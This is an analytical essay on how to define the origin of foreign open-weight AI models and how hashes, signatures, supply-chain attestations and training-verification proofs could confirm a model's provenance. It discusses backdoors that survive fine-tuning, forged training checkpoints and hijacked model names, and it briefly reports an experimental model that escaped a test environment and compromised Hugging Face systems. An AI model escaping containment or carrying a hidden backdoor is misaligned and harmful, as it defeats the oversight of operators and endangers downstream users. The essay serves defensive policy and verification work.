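| Distilled it into a new model | Probably allowed | Probably American |

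The renamed version is the simplest case. A name alone counts for little under either test, and anyone who has DeepSeek's original files can detect the renaming by comparing hashes. Quantization changes the hashes, so that comparison no longer works, but the American firm can hardly claim to have developed weights that are rounded copies of DeepSeek's. Like the treated corks, the quantized model is easier to use but is not a different sort of thing.

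Fine-tuning is harder to judge. If DeepSeek trained the base model on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the same estimate as before. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens of emergency records would take about 4.2 × 10²⁰, or 1/15,000 as many. Measured by computation, the assistant is almost entirely Chinese. But fine-tuning has also turned a general model into a medical tool, and the American firm can cite the memory chip, whose programming gave it a function. A customs official might answer that the base model could already rank patients, only less well, so the firm had refined an existing article.

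In the fourth version, the firm trains the model on another 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 57 percent of the combined total. The American firm now has a strong claim to be the developer. The customs test depends only on where the last substantial transformation took place, so DeepSeek's large contribution would no longer affect the answer. The European Commission's one-third threshold is much lower, but it determines who must document a modified model, not the model's origin.

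If an American firm trains a new model from scratch on DeepSeek's answers, the distilled version is a different model and contains no Chinese weights. But a contractor that queried DeepSeek's model to produce training data as part of a defense contract would have been using covered AI at that point, even if the resulting model is allowed.

The customs test suits tariffs, which need one country for each product. It works less well for security, because it ignores everything that happened before the last transformation. Suppose DeepSeek had put a backdoor in the base model. Further training might remove it, but might leave it intact if the new data never included the trigger. In that case, the model would count as American but still contain the backdoor.

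### Defining a derivative

Legislators could define foreign models by their ancestry. The narrowest such definition would cover only exact copies and quantized versions, and a firm could avoid it with a day of fine-tuning. A broader one would cover any model trained from the foreign weights, however long the training lasted. This rule would be clear and hard to evade with a little more training. But it would treat the 57-percent-American model as foreign, along with every model built from it, perhaps even decades later, when no one could say what remained of the original.

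A threshold in between needs something to measure, and the share of unchanged weights is a poor choice. Full fine-tuning can change nearly every weight slightly, so the share would be close to zero. Other methods keep all the original weights and add a small set of new ones, so the share would be 100 percent. Yet the two models could give very similar answers. The amount of computing each developer used is a better measure of their work, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular behaviour survived, and an inspector cannot determine it from the finished weights. For merged models, someone would also have to decide whether one Chinese parent among five is enough to make the model foreign.

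If the definition of a foreign model included distillation, a Chinese model trained on an American model's answers would count as partly American. US officials who accuse Chinese laboratories of copying American models this way would presumably not want to exempt those models from the ban. A definition could avoid this by counting only distillation from Chinese models, but it would then cover American models trained on public text that happened to include answers from Qwen.

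The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, raises several of these difficulties in arguing against a ban. It asks what would happen to a Chinese model that a US startup improves, or to a derivative later hosted in Europe. These questions have workable answers for particular purposes, but I doubt that one definition can serve defense procurement, public disclosure and trade policy equally well.

 

### Are origin rules justified?

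Supporters of origin rules give three main reasons, and each would justify a different rule.

One argument for a rule based on nationality is that Chinese developers copied American technology. Citing federal investigations, the House chairmen say that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models and reproduce some of their abilities. In a July letter described by CEPA, a Washington think tank, technology companies urged policymakers not to confuse distillation, which every major laboratory uses, with unlawful misappropriation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration objects to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" but not to the technique itself. If copying is the offence, sanctions on the companies responsible are a better answer than a rule about nationality, which would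 also punish Chinese developers that had copied nothing.

Dependence is a stronger reason. The House report compares Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread because it was cheap. Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace that equipment. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) makes a similar comparison and argues that China gives the weights away to sell the products around them. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately in most of its other uses. A company can also keep running weights it has already downloaded, whatever Beijing decides. It depends on China mainly for the next version, so a rule aimed at dependence should be based much more on how easily a company can switch than on a model's distant ancestors.

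The remaining reason is hidden behaviour. The House report warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. Opponents reply that open-weight models run locally send no data back to China, and IANS reports that the committees themselves accept that user data is much less likely to reach China if the servers are American. This reply is convincing for a triage assistant on a hospital server with no internet connection. It is weaker for a coding tool like Composer 2, because the model could introduce a flaw into the software it writes, wherever the servers are. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, also says that risks remain when companies run the models on their own infrastructure.

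Origin is a crude guide to safety. The Atlantic Council describes a case in which an experimental model from OpenAI, an American company, reportedly escaped a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which then used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate. A rule based on origin would have excluded the Chinese model but allowed the one that caused the damage. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues for building up evidence through testing rather than banning Chinese models or ignoring their risks. Industry wants few restrictions. According to an earlier Just Security article, 179 AI companies, later joined by OpenAI, Google and others, urged officials not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. They may be right, but many of them profit from open models, which is a reason to want other evidence.

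Defenders of origin rules can answer that no test rules out a backdoor, so a buyer with a lot to lose should also consider who had the opportunity to plant one. This argument is reasonable for weapons systems but much weaker for holiday bookings. It also assumes that the buyer knows the model's origin. If the authority cannot verify suppliers' claims, a ban will mostly exclude suppliers that admit to using a Chinese base model, while those that rename the same model keep their contracts.

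## Can a hash or a signature show that the files are the declared ones?

A matching hash shows with near certainty that the files are the declared ones, if the importer has a trustworthy hash to compare it with. A signature shows who vouched for that trustworthy hash. A mismatch proves much less than a match, because many ordinary, legitimate operations change a model's files.

### How the check works

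The usual choice is SHA-256, one of the hash functions that NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (2015) defines for the US government. It turns a file of practically any length into 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The computer pads the file and cuts it into blocks of 64 bytes. It mixes the first block with a fixed starting value, mixes the result with the second block, and continues to the end of the file. Since each result feeds into the next, changing one bit anywhere in the file almost certainly produces a completely different hash.

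There are far more possible files than 256-bit values, so some files must share a hash. The check works because nobody knows how to find such files. A hash function is collision resistant if it is infeasible to find any two inputs with the same hash. For SHA-256, a brute-force search would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need about 10 trillion years.

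Collision resistance matters most when the supplier is dishonest. If the triage maker could construct two models with the same hash, it could send the good one for testing and sell the bad one. In 2017, researchers published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a declaration that relies on SHA-1, an older function, is weaker evidence.

The triage assistant's base model takes up 140 GB. eBASH's *Measurements of hash functions on one machine* (2026) gives a speed of 2.05 processor cycles per byte for SHA-256 on a 2023 Intel chip. At 3 billion cycles a second, one processor core would need

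140 × 10⁹ × 2.05 ÷ (3 × 10⁹) ≈ 96 seconds.

The disk would have to deliver about 1.5 GB a second to keep up with the hashing. An old hard disk that reads 150 MB a second would stretch the job to about 16 minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) likewise puts the time for a 100 GB model at several minutes. The importer then compares the resulting hash with the declared one, and all 64 characters must match.

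A single check at import therefore takes little time. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) argues that operators should ideally check a model every time they use it, because an insider can alter the files after delivery. It cites an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Sentry's software hashes the files on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model, and was up to 269 times faster than ordinary hashing. With SHA-256 it was at most 30 times faster, because modern CPUs already have special instructions for that algorithm. A hospital that restarts its server once a week can probably wait for ordinary hashing to finish.

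### Models split over many files

Developers usually split a large model into many files. The 140 GB base model might come as 30 files of a little under 5 GB, plus the tokenizer and configuration. A manifest lists all these files with the hash of each. The importer can hash the manifest to get one short value for the whole folder, and any missing, altered or renamed file will show up as a difference.

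A hash tree also produces a single value, called the root. The computer hashes each block of data separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only the root remains. Gan and Ghodsi use blocks of 8,192 bytes by default, so the base model would have about 17 million blocks and the tree about 25 rounds of pairing. To check one block against the root, an inspector needs only that block and about 25 hashes from the tree. Many processors can also share the work of building the tree, which they cannot do with a single run of SHA-256.

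The root of a hash tree differs from the plain SHA-256 hash of the same file, and it changes with the block size. A declaration that gives a hash therefore also has to include the method the maker used to compute it. Otherwise, an honest importer may get a different hash from an identical file.

Gan and Ghodsi's software can produce a separate hash for each layer of a model. If a developer fine-tunes only the last few layers, the hashes of the other layers will still match the parent model's. These matches would be strong evidence of lineage, but full fine-tuning or quantization eliminates them.

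### Signing a model step by step

A list of hashes on a website has an obvious weakness, which is that anyone who can replace the model there can probably replace the list as well. A digital signature makes this harder, because the attacker would also need the signer's secret key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Signing and checking a model this way takes five steps:

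1. The signer's program hashes every file, including the weights, tokenizer and configuration, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with the signer's private key, so that one signature covers all the files.
3. It puts the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in a separate file, and leaves the model as it was.
4. The recipient's program uses the matching public key to check the signature on the manifest.
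5. It hashes the files it received and compares the results with the manifest.

OpenSSF released free software for signing models in April 2025, and it works with any type of model file. The recipient may still struggle to tell whose key made a signature, because anybody can create a key and call it Alibaba's. A third party can help by issuing a certificate stating that a key belongs to a particular person or organisation. The specification also allows bare keys and certificates that signers issue to themselves. An importer that accepts one of these needs to get the key some other way, such as in the sales contract.

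Sigstore is a free signing service that lets developers sign models without having to guard a key for years. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signer proves its identity with an existing online account and receives a certificate tied to that account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log. Anyone can add entries to the log, but nobody can remove them without detection. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that the signature file includes proof that the entry is in the log.

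To verify the signature, the importer must enter the account it expects and the company that vouches for that account. An importer that doesn't know who should have signed the triage assistant can't complete the check. A successful check shows only that the signer controlled that account, so the importer still has to connect the account with the company named on the declaration of conformity.

A developer can use the log to find signatures that somebody else made in its name, but only if it checks. The triage maker could still sign one model for the authority and another for hospitals, and both signatures would be valid. The log would contain both entries, but someone would have to find and compare them. The argument in Google (2025) that because of the log "any user would get the exact same model" therefore seems too strong.

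### Who signs in 2026?

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites NVIDIA, which signs the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, as an example of model signing in practice. Google recommends Sigstore as the default, and Maruseac and colleagues list Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others among the companies that helped with the specification. But supporting a standard is easier than signing every release, so an importer should not count on finding a signature on a popular open-weight model.

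Model hubs mostly do not verify that files are the declared ones. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Hugging Face was the only hub it compared that had active, documented security measures. Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code and leaked passwords, and labels a model "Safe" if the scans find nothing. TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub rely on controlled file formats instead, and PyTorch Hub runs whatever code a repository contains. A "Safe" label helps anyone about to open the file, but it does not show who made the model or whether it is the declared one.

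### Honest changes that break a match

A file's hash depends on how the file stores the weights as well as on the weights themselves. Two common file formats may store the same 70 billion weights in a different order and with different headers, which gives the files different hashes. Even if two developers use the same format, one may split the model into 30 files and the other into 15, and then none of the weight files will match.

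Two engineers can convert a model in exactly the same way and get files with different hashes because their folders have different names. Liu and Tsai studied GGUF, a popular format for models that people run on their own computers, and llama.cpp, the program that usually creates and runs these files. When llama.cpp quantizes a model using calibration data, it writes the location of the calibration file, including the folder names, into the finished model.

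Quantizing the 140 GB model to about 35 GB rounds its weights, which changes the hash, and the importer cannot undo the rounding. If 0.413 and 0.414 both became 0.41, the importer cannot tell from the smaller file which value the maker started with. Even brief fine-tuning also changes the hash. A hash mismatch between the triage assistant and its base model is therefore not a sign of dishonesty.

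If a developer fine-tunes a model only by adding weights and delivers these in a separate file, the base model's files still match their existing hashes, and the importer needs a new hash only for the added file. If the developer merges the added weights into the base model before delivery, the merged weights no longer match and need a new hash.

Someone can also change nearly every byte in a model's weight files without changing what the model does. Suppose a network has two neurons, the units that make up a layer. One multiplies the input by 2 and the other by 3, and the output is 5 times the first result plus 7 times the second. The file stores 2, 3, 5, 7. If someone swaps the neurons, the file stores 3, 2, 7, 5. For an input of 1, the original gives 5 × 2 + 7 × 3 = 31, and the swapped version gives 7 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 31.

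The same holds for real layers. Take a pair of layers that computes

y = W₂ σ(W₁x + b),

where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b is a list of constants and σ is a simple function that acts on each neuron separately. Let P be a table that reorders the neurons, and Pᵀ the table that puts them back. Replacing W₁ with PW₁, b with Pb and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ gives

W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁x + Pb) = W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x + b) = y.

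In practice, reordering a layer's neurons may change the model's answers very slightly, because it changes the order of addition and computers round their sums. A layer with 1,000 neurons has 1,000! possible orders, a number with more than 2,500 digits, and nearly every order gives a different hash. The hash can't show whether an engineer reordered the neurons to make the model run faster or a seller did it to disguise a copied model.

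### Making honest copies match

One remedy is a canonical format, an agreed way to lay out the weights before hashing them. The rules could fix the order of the layers, the number of bits per weight and the treatment of headers, so that the file format and the number of files no longer affected the hash. Liu and Tsai do something similar by hashing each table of weights separately and ignoring the descriptive data around it. The rules could also sort each layer's neurons into a standard order, which would undo simple reordering. A canonical format does not help with quantization or fine-tuning, because these change the values of the weights. Inspectors would also have to hash the tokenizer and the template that formats users' messages, since someone can plant a backdoor in the template without touching the weights.

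A simpler remedy is for the provider to declare a hash for every version it approves. The triage maker would list one manifest for the 16-bit assistant and another for the 4-bit version that hospitals install. Spoczynski and Melara point out that every fine-tuning or quantization requires a new hash and a new signature. That is a lot of work for a company with thousands of variants, but not for the maker of a medical product with three or four versions. However, the importer must trust the maker's claim that the 4-bit version came from the 16-bit one.

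An inspector could test that claim by repeating the conversion. The maker would declare the starting weights and exact settings, the inspector would run the same program, and the resulting file should have the same hash as the maker's. Liu and Tsai checked whether this is possible today for the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained suitable files. None of the 198 recorded enough to repeat the conversion exactly, partly because GGUF has no place to record how the conversion program was built. By the looser of two counts, the starting weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of them.

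They then tried the conversion on eight files from four repositories. Using only the information in the model cards, they reproduced one. The model cards left out the recipe, which is needed because "4-bit" models often keep some parts at higher precision, and a setting that determines when the processor rounds. If a computer keeps two digits, 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.02 comes to 1.4 if it rounds after multiplying, but 1.5 if it rounds only at the end. With both details supplied, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors and five on ARM processors, the type in recent Apple computers.

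The calibration file was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recalculated one publisher's file from the same text, and none of its 186 entries came out identical. The typical difference was only about 0.0055 percent, but it changed 141 of the finished model's 335 tables of weights. A maker therefore has to supply the calibration file itself along with its hash.

These problems look fixable. One compiler setting gave identical results on the machines and formats that Liu and Tsai compared directly, with no measurable loss of quality, but it was still not the default in September 2026. They propose that whoever converts a model should sign a manifest of the starting weights, recipe, calibration file and software settings, so that independent parties can repeat the conversion and publish the result. Their successful trials used small models from a single publisher, and conversions that run on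 GPUs may be harder to repeat.

Repeating only a random sample of the conversion saves time, but is likely to miss a change that affects very few pieces. If m of a model's N pieces are wrong and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − e^(−km/N) when k is small compared with N. The triage assistant has about 273 million pieces if each is a group of 256 weights. If 1,000 are wrong, checking about 820,000 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one is wrong, the inspector has to check 95 percent of the pieces for the same chance, so sampling saves little time. Accepting a near match is also risky, because Liu and Tsai found that some deliberate changes are small enough to pass for rounding differences.

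Checking the triage assistant would start from the fine-tuned 16-bit weights, which only the maker has. The maker could reasonably refuse to give them to an importer but share them with an authority in confidence. The authority could then confirm that the hospital's 35 GB file came from the 140 GB model in the test report. Repeating the fine-tuning would be much harder.

### Where the reference copy comes from

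The obvious source of a reference copy is the developer's page on a hub. Hugging Face identifies models by account name and model name, and the account can change hands. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) found that when a developer deletes its account, anyone can register the name again and upload a different model at the old address.

Sometimes the old address stops working until somebody claims it, which warns users that something has changed. But if the developer moved its models to a new account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirects users to the new address and everything seems normal. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops and users get the stranger's model.

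Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on real services. They registered abandoned names whose models were still in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, and uploaded replacement models under those names. Both services deployed the replacements, and code in them gave the researchers access to the machines running them. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. They describe no criminal use of the method. Google now scans for abandoned models every day, but the researchers considered the wider problem unsolved when they published in September 2025.

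If a stranger took over the base model's name, the importer's comparison might wrongly suggest that an honest triage maker had lied. A dishonest maker could take over the name and upload the model it had really used, so that the "reference copy" supported its false claim.

Saraf and Balassiano advise users to specify an exact saved version, or commit, instead of only a name, and to keep their own copies of important models. A new owner of the name cannot easily recreate the old commit, because its identifier is a hash. That hash is normally SHA-1, so an importer should record SHA-256 values as well. A signature from the original developer would also expose replaced files, since a stranger can take over the name without getting the developer's signing key.

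Every reference copy of the finished triage assistant comes from its maker, but getting the hash early still helps the importer. If the maker deposits the hash with an authority before testing, as makers of gambling and voting machines do in some places, it can't later substitute the hash of a cheaper model. The authority could store only the hashes, which take up almost no space. But if a hospital's file fails to match, the hash doesn't show what changed, so an investigator would want the full 140 GB reference copy.

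### What does a match support?

A matching hash supports the claim that the files the importer hashed were the declared ones at that time. It does not show what the hospital's server will load next month or what the maker's remote service is running.

A match supports a lineage claim only if the maker says it passed on another developer's model unchanged, or if the maker left whole files or layers of that model untouched. The triage assistant's claim needs other evidence.

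A matching hash provides no direct evidence for a claim about how the model was made, because the maker could publish a correct hash whatever data it had used. Signed statements about training can add evidence, but they still depend on the signer telling the truth.

A signature also doesn't guarantee that a model is sound. Liu and Tsai note that a dishonest converter can validly sign a file that contains a backdoor. Repeating the conversion would expose a backdoor that the converter added, but not one that was already in the starting weights. The signature does identify someone to hold responsible, unless a thief has used the signer's key or account.

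A matching hash can indirectly support a claim about how the model behaves. If the test report gives the hash of the tested model, and the hospital's files have the same hash, the results apply to the hospital's model as long as it runs with the same software and system prompt.

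## Can supply-chain records show how a model was made?

Signed records can show who vouched for each step in making a model and whether their accounts are consistent. They can show that an account is true only if someone other than the maker witnessed the step or can repeat it. This seriously limits their use for checking claims about how a model was made, such as the triage maker's claim to have trained on emergency records.

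### How a chain of records works

An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made a file or what is running on a machine. The best-known framework for writing and checking such statements about software is in-toto. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each statement identifies its subject by hash, which ties it to one exact file rather than to a version name such as "version 2.1". The rest contains the claim, for example that a certain program turned certain inputs into this file.

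The checker also needs to know which people or systems were allowed to perform each step. The project's owner names them in a signed file called a layout, according to a 2023 guest post for SLSA, a set of industry guidelines on software supply chains. The checking software then compares the records with the layout.

In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose using in-toto statements for language models. A training record would identify the datasets, code, software environment and chip type, and would include hashes of the training settings and logs. Anyone about to use a model would first run an automatic check that quarantines models with too little evidence. Tan and colleagues have not yet published results from trying this.

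### Four records for the triage assistant

The triage assistant could come with these four records, in which the short codes stand for full hashes:

| Step | Signer | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training the base model | Base model's developer | Training text `4c19` | Base weights `7b1e` |
| 2. Preparing the data | Triage maker | Hospital records `a052` | Training set `93d0` |
| 3. Fine-tuning | Triage maker | Base weights `7b1e`, training set `93d0` | 16-bit assistant `c84f` |
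| 4. Quantization | Triage maker | 16-bit assistant `c84f` | 4-bit assistant `2e6a` |

The importer traces the records backwards from the weights it received. It hashes them, gets `2e6a`, and finds that value in record 4. That record's input, `c84f`, is the output of record 3, whose inputs lead back to records 1 and 2. The importer can also download the base model and confirm that its hash is `7b1e`. It never sees the hospital records, the training set or the 16-bit assistant.

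The effect of a missing record depends on which one is missing. Without record 4, nothing connects the delivered file to the other three records. Without record 3, the importer knows that the product came from `c84f` but not where `c84f` came from. Without record 2, the claim about the base model is unaffected, but `93d0` could be the hash of any data. An importer can most easily do without record 1, because the hash still identifies the base weights. The importer would then have no account of how the developer trained them.

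A false record can do more harm than a missing one, because the importer may not notice it. Suppose the maker fine-tuned a cheaper model, `5d77`, but wrote `7b1e` in record 3. Every hash still connects, every signature is valid, and both files the importer can check match their records. To discover the lie, someone has to compare the assistant's weights with the base model's or repeat the fine-tuning. A typing error in the same record would probably break the chain at once.

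The maker could also leave something out, such as a second training set scraped from a patient forum. A record lists only the inputs that somebody declared, and the importer cannot tell whether the list is complete. Records for ordinary software have this problem even when nobody is trying to cheat. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) cites research that found faulty build rules in 31 open-source projects, and notes that information about what a program depends on is often wrong.

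Records can at least be made hard to change later. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system in which each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs. If the triage maker later changed record 2, the hash in record 3 would no longer match, and correcting record 3 would cause the same mismatch in record 4. A maker could still falsify all the records from the start.

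### How hard is a record to forge?

SLSA grades software builds by how hard their records are to forge. SLSA's *Build* page describes a level 1 record as "trivial to bypass or forge", although it helps prevent mistakes. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. Level 3 adds protections that keep the signing key away from the customer's code. If the triage maker rented a cloud company's training service at level 3, the cloud company would sign record 3. To forge it, the maker would have to break into the service or find an accomplice there.

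Even then, the checker has to trust the service. An older version of the SLSA format says there is "no option but to trust the builder". The current SLSA specification also excludes organisations that intentionally produce malicious software. That is reasonable for a company protecting its own products from intruders, but an importer has to consider that the supplier may be dishonest. A high level also does not cover a product's ingredients, so a level 3 assistant could be built on a base model with no records.

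### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials lists what went into a product, and a chain of attestations describes the steps used to make it. The two main formats for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI. SPDX's AI profile includes fields for training settings, data preparation, limitations and energy use. CycloneDX can attach a model card to a model and list its hashes, its datasets and the models it was derived from. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against automatically treating such an inventory as proof that a system is safe or meets its requirements.

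In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for these documents. The cybersecurity agencies of all seven countries had agreed on the list in collaboration with the European Commission. It covers the document itself, the system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The list is voluntary, but unlike the EU's Annex IV, it includes a hash for each model and each dataset. An author without access to the model file should mark its hash as unknown.

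Some of these fields are much easier to check than others:

| Field | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the model | The importer, using the delivered files |
| Architecture and number of parameters | The importer, using the delivered files |
| Parent model | The importer, in part, by comparing weights or answers |
| Known limitations | The importer, in part, by testing |
| Hash of a dataset | Anyone who has the data |
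| Origin of a dataset | Mainly the organisations that supplied it |
| Training methods | Someone who watched the training or can repeat it |

For the triage importer, the last three rows are bare statements, although the dataset's hash can help an authority that later obtains the data.

### How complete are the records on public hubs?

Erfan and colleagues used an automatic tool to generate a bill of materials for each of the 97,940 Hugging Face models they studied. The tool fills in what it can from the model's page and scores the result out of 100. The average score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7.

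Even these middling scores overstate how much the bills disclose, because basic identifying fields such as the model's name were complete for every model, while the part based on the model card averaged only 19.51 percent. About a quarter of the bills included training settings, 17 percent listed technical limitations and 10 percent included a safety risk assessment. Nearly all had something in the description field, but only 211 had more than a placeholder there.

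The tool may have caused some of the gaps. Several fields, including the one for information about training, were empty for every model, and it is hard to believe that none of the 97,940 pages discussed training. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracted information may have affected the results.

A high score is not evidence of first-hand knowledge either, because many of the 269 top-scoring models were redistributed or quantized versions of well-known models, and their uploaders could have copied the originals' documentation. An importer would learn more from a bill that separates what the supplier declared from what software detected. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* describes a tool, kBs-aibom, that labels each field as declared, inferred or unresolved.

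### What can a chip vouch for?

With hardware attestation, evidence about a computation comes from a signature by the chip that ran it rather than from the model maker's claims. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

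*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains how this works on NVIDIA's GPUs. Each GPU has a unique built-in secret. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a key, which it uses to sign its reports. A customer checks the signature through a chain of five certificates ending in a root certificate. The report identifies the GPU's firmware and driver, and a separate report from the main processor covers the rest of the software.

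For the triage assistant, the maker could run a published fine-tuning program in such an environment. The program would hash the base weights and the training set as it read them, hash the finished weights, and put all three hashes in a signed report. The importer could then be fairly confident that this program had turned `7b1e` and `93d0` into `c84f`, so the lie about the cheaper base model would fail. The maker wouldn't have to show anyone the patient data. *Laminator* (2024) uses the same idea to make entries on model cards verifiable.

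Somebody still has to read the program and confirm that it does what it should and can't take in undeclared data. The chip also can't detect whether the emergency records in `93d0` are real or invented.

Estimates of how much protecting GPUs slows training differ widely. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average with protection as without it, because the GPUs constantly exchange results and each message must be encrypted and checked. Sending fewer, larger messages greatly reduced the slowdown, but their largest model, GPT-2-XL, still took about three times as long.

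*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a much smaller slowdown of 10 to 13 percent for training on one machine with eight recent GPUs, although one lower-precision setup took 24 percent longer. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures. The two studies also trained different models in different ways.

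If the newer figures hold, this protection is practical for the triage maker. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured on a 41-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning the assistant on a billion tokens would take their machine about 26.5 hours with protection and 23.3 hours without. Large developers train across thousands of GPUs in many machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training at that scale, but they expect it to be harder to protect because the protection blocks the usual fast transfers between GPUs in different machines.

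In 2025, researchers also published physical attacks that weakened some of these products. The attacks require access to the hardware, so they are less of a concern for a customer renting machines from a reputable cloud company than for the triage importer when the maker owns the machines. In that case, the maker has both the access and a motive to attack. Atlas treats dishonest makers as a threat but leaves physical attacks out of scope. For import checks, an attestation from an independent data centre is therefore stronger evidence than one from the maker's own premises.

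### Repeating part of the training

An inspector who distrusts both the maker and the chip could repeat the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) argues that this is unworkable for large models because the developer is unlikely to hand over its data and weights, and a full repeat requires as much computing as the original. On the machine described above, retraining the triage assistant's base model would take about 40 years.

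*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a cheaper method. During training, the developer saves checkpoints of the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. The inspector picks a checkpoint, Wᵢ, repeats the next k steps with the recorded data, and gets weights W′ᵢ₊ₖ. It accepts the segment if

‖W′ᵢ₊ₖ − Wᵢ₊ₖ‖ ≤ δ,

meaning that the distance between its result and the developer's next checkpoint is no more than a tolerance δ.

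The tolerance is necessary because repeating the same training rarely gives exactly the same result. GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order, so rounding can give slightly different sums. These differences grow as training continues, so the inspector repeats short segments, each starting from a saved checkpoint. Developers can force a fixed order, but in the *Proof-of-Learning* experiments this made training much slower and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point.

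Checkpoints also take up a lot of space. To restart training properly, the inspector usually needs the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights, which together take about 12 bytes per parameter. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that is 840 GB per checkpoint, or 84 TB for a hundred checkpoints.

The tolerance was also a weakness. Other researchers soon showed that a forger could make checkpoints that passed inspection with far less computation than real training, and several of the method's inventors later published further attacks. In one simple version, the forger places fake checkpoints less than δ apart. The inspector's short run then ends within the tolerance even though the claimed training never happened.

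Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud responded in 2023 with *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Their method requires developers to commit to their random choices in advance, which leaves less freedom to construct a false training history. It also uses the fact that a model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen. If the triage maker claims that a checkpoint came immediately after training on certain patient records, the model's error on those records should have dropped. Their checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. But an inspector can test for this drop only on data it has, so the test is little help in finding the undeclared patient forum.

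Researchers have since tried to remove the tolerance or make it harder to exploit. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the developer records its rounding decisions so that an auditor with a different type of GPU can reproduce the training exactly. If their results differ, they compare hashes of their checkpoints to find where the training diverged. The auditor also has to train the whole model, and the largest model tested had 117 million parameters, about 1/600 as many as the triage assistant.

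*SciCheck* (2026) keeps a tolerance but compares the error with how far the weights moved during the segment, which should prevent developers from cheating by placing checkpoints close together. The developer publishes a hash of its checkpoints before a public source of randomness determines which segments the inspector will repeat. The developer can then delete most of the other checkpoints, which greatly reduces storage. As with a sampled conversion, repeating a few segments will probably expose a run that is mostly fake but miss backdoor data in a single segment.

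Another approach is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies such proofs to the data batches and updates in a fine-tuning run. It relies on separate provenance records to establish which datasets the developer was allowed to use. These proofs would suit a developer that can't share patient records, but they generally take far more computing than the training step they prove.

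The triage assistant is an easier case than most of this research assumes, because only the fine-tuning needs checking and repeating it in full would take about a day on eight GPUs. A European authority can already demand the training data under Article 74. It would also need the maker's code, settings and checkpoints. If the maker has thrown these away, the check is impossible, though the maker may have done nothing wrong.

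### Who vouches for the records?

The main objection to supply-chain records is that the party being inspected writes them. When someone else vouches for a record, it is often a foreign auditor, cloud company or chip maker. A European authority that accepts an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU is trusting an American company to protect its keys and design its chips properly. A Chinese developer that trained on Chinese chips would need an attestation from a Chinese manufacturer, and American officials might well reject it.

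Public logs are a partial answer. If the maker of a triage model has to publish the hash of each record on the day it finishes the step, it can't alter its records after an accident without detection. But the log doesn't verify that a record was true when the maker added it.

Outside witnesses help more, because they can contradict the maker. The hospital that supplied the emergency records could sign the hash `a052`, the base model's developer could sign `7b1e`, and a cloud company could sign the fine-tuning record. The maker would then need an accomplice for each false entry. The hospital's signature is probably the most worthwhile, because it takes almost no effort and the hospital knows whether the records are real, which no chip or auditor can determine from the data alone. The signature does not show that the maker prepared the training set from those records, so someone still has to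 check record 2.

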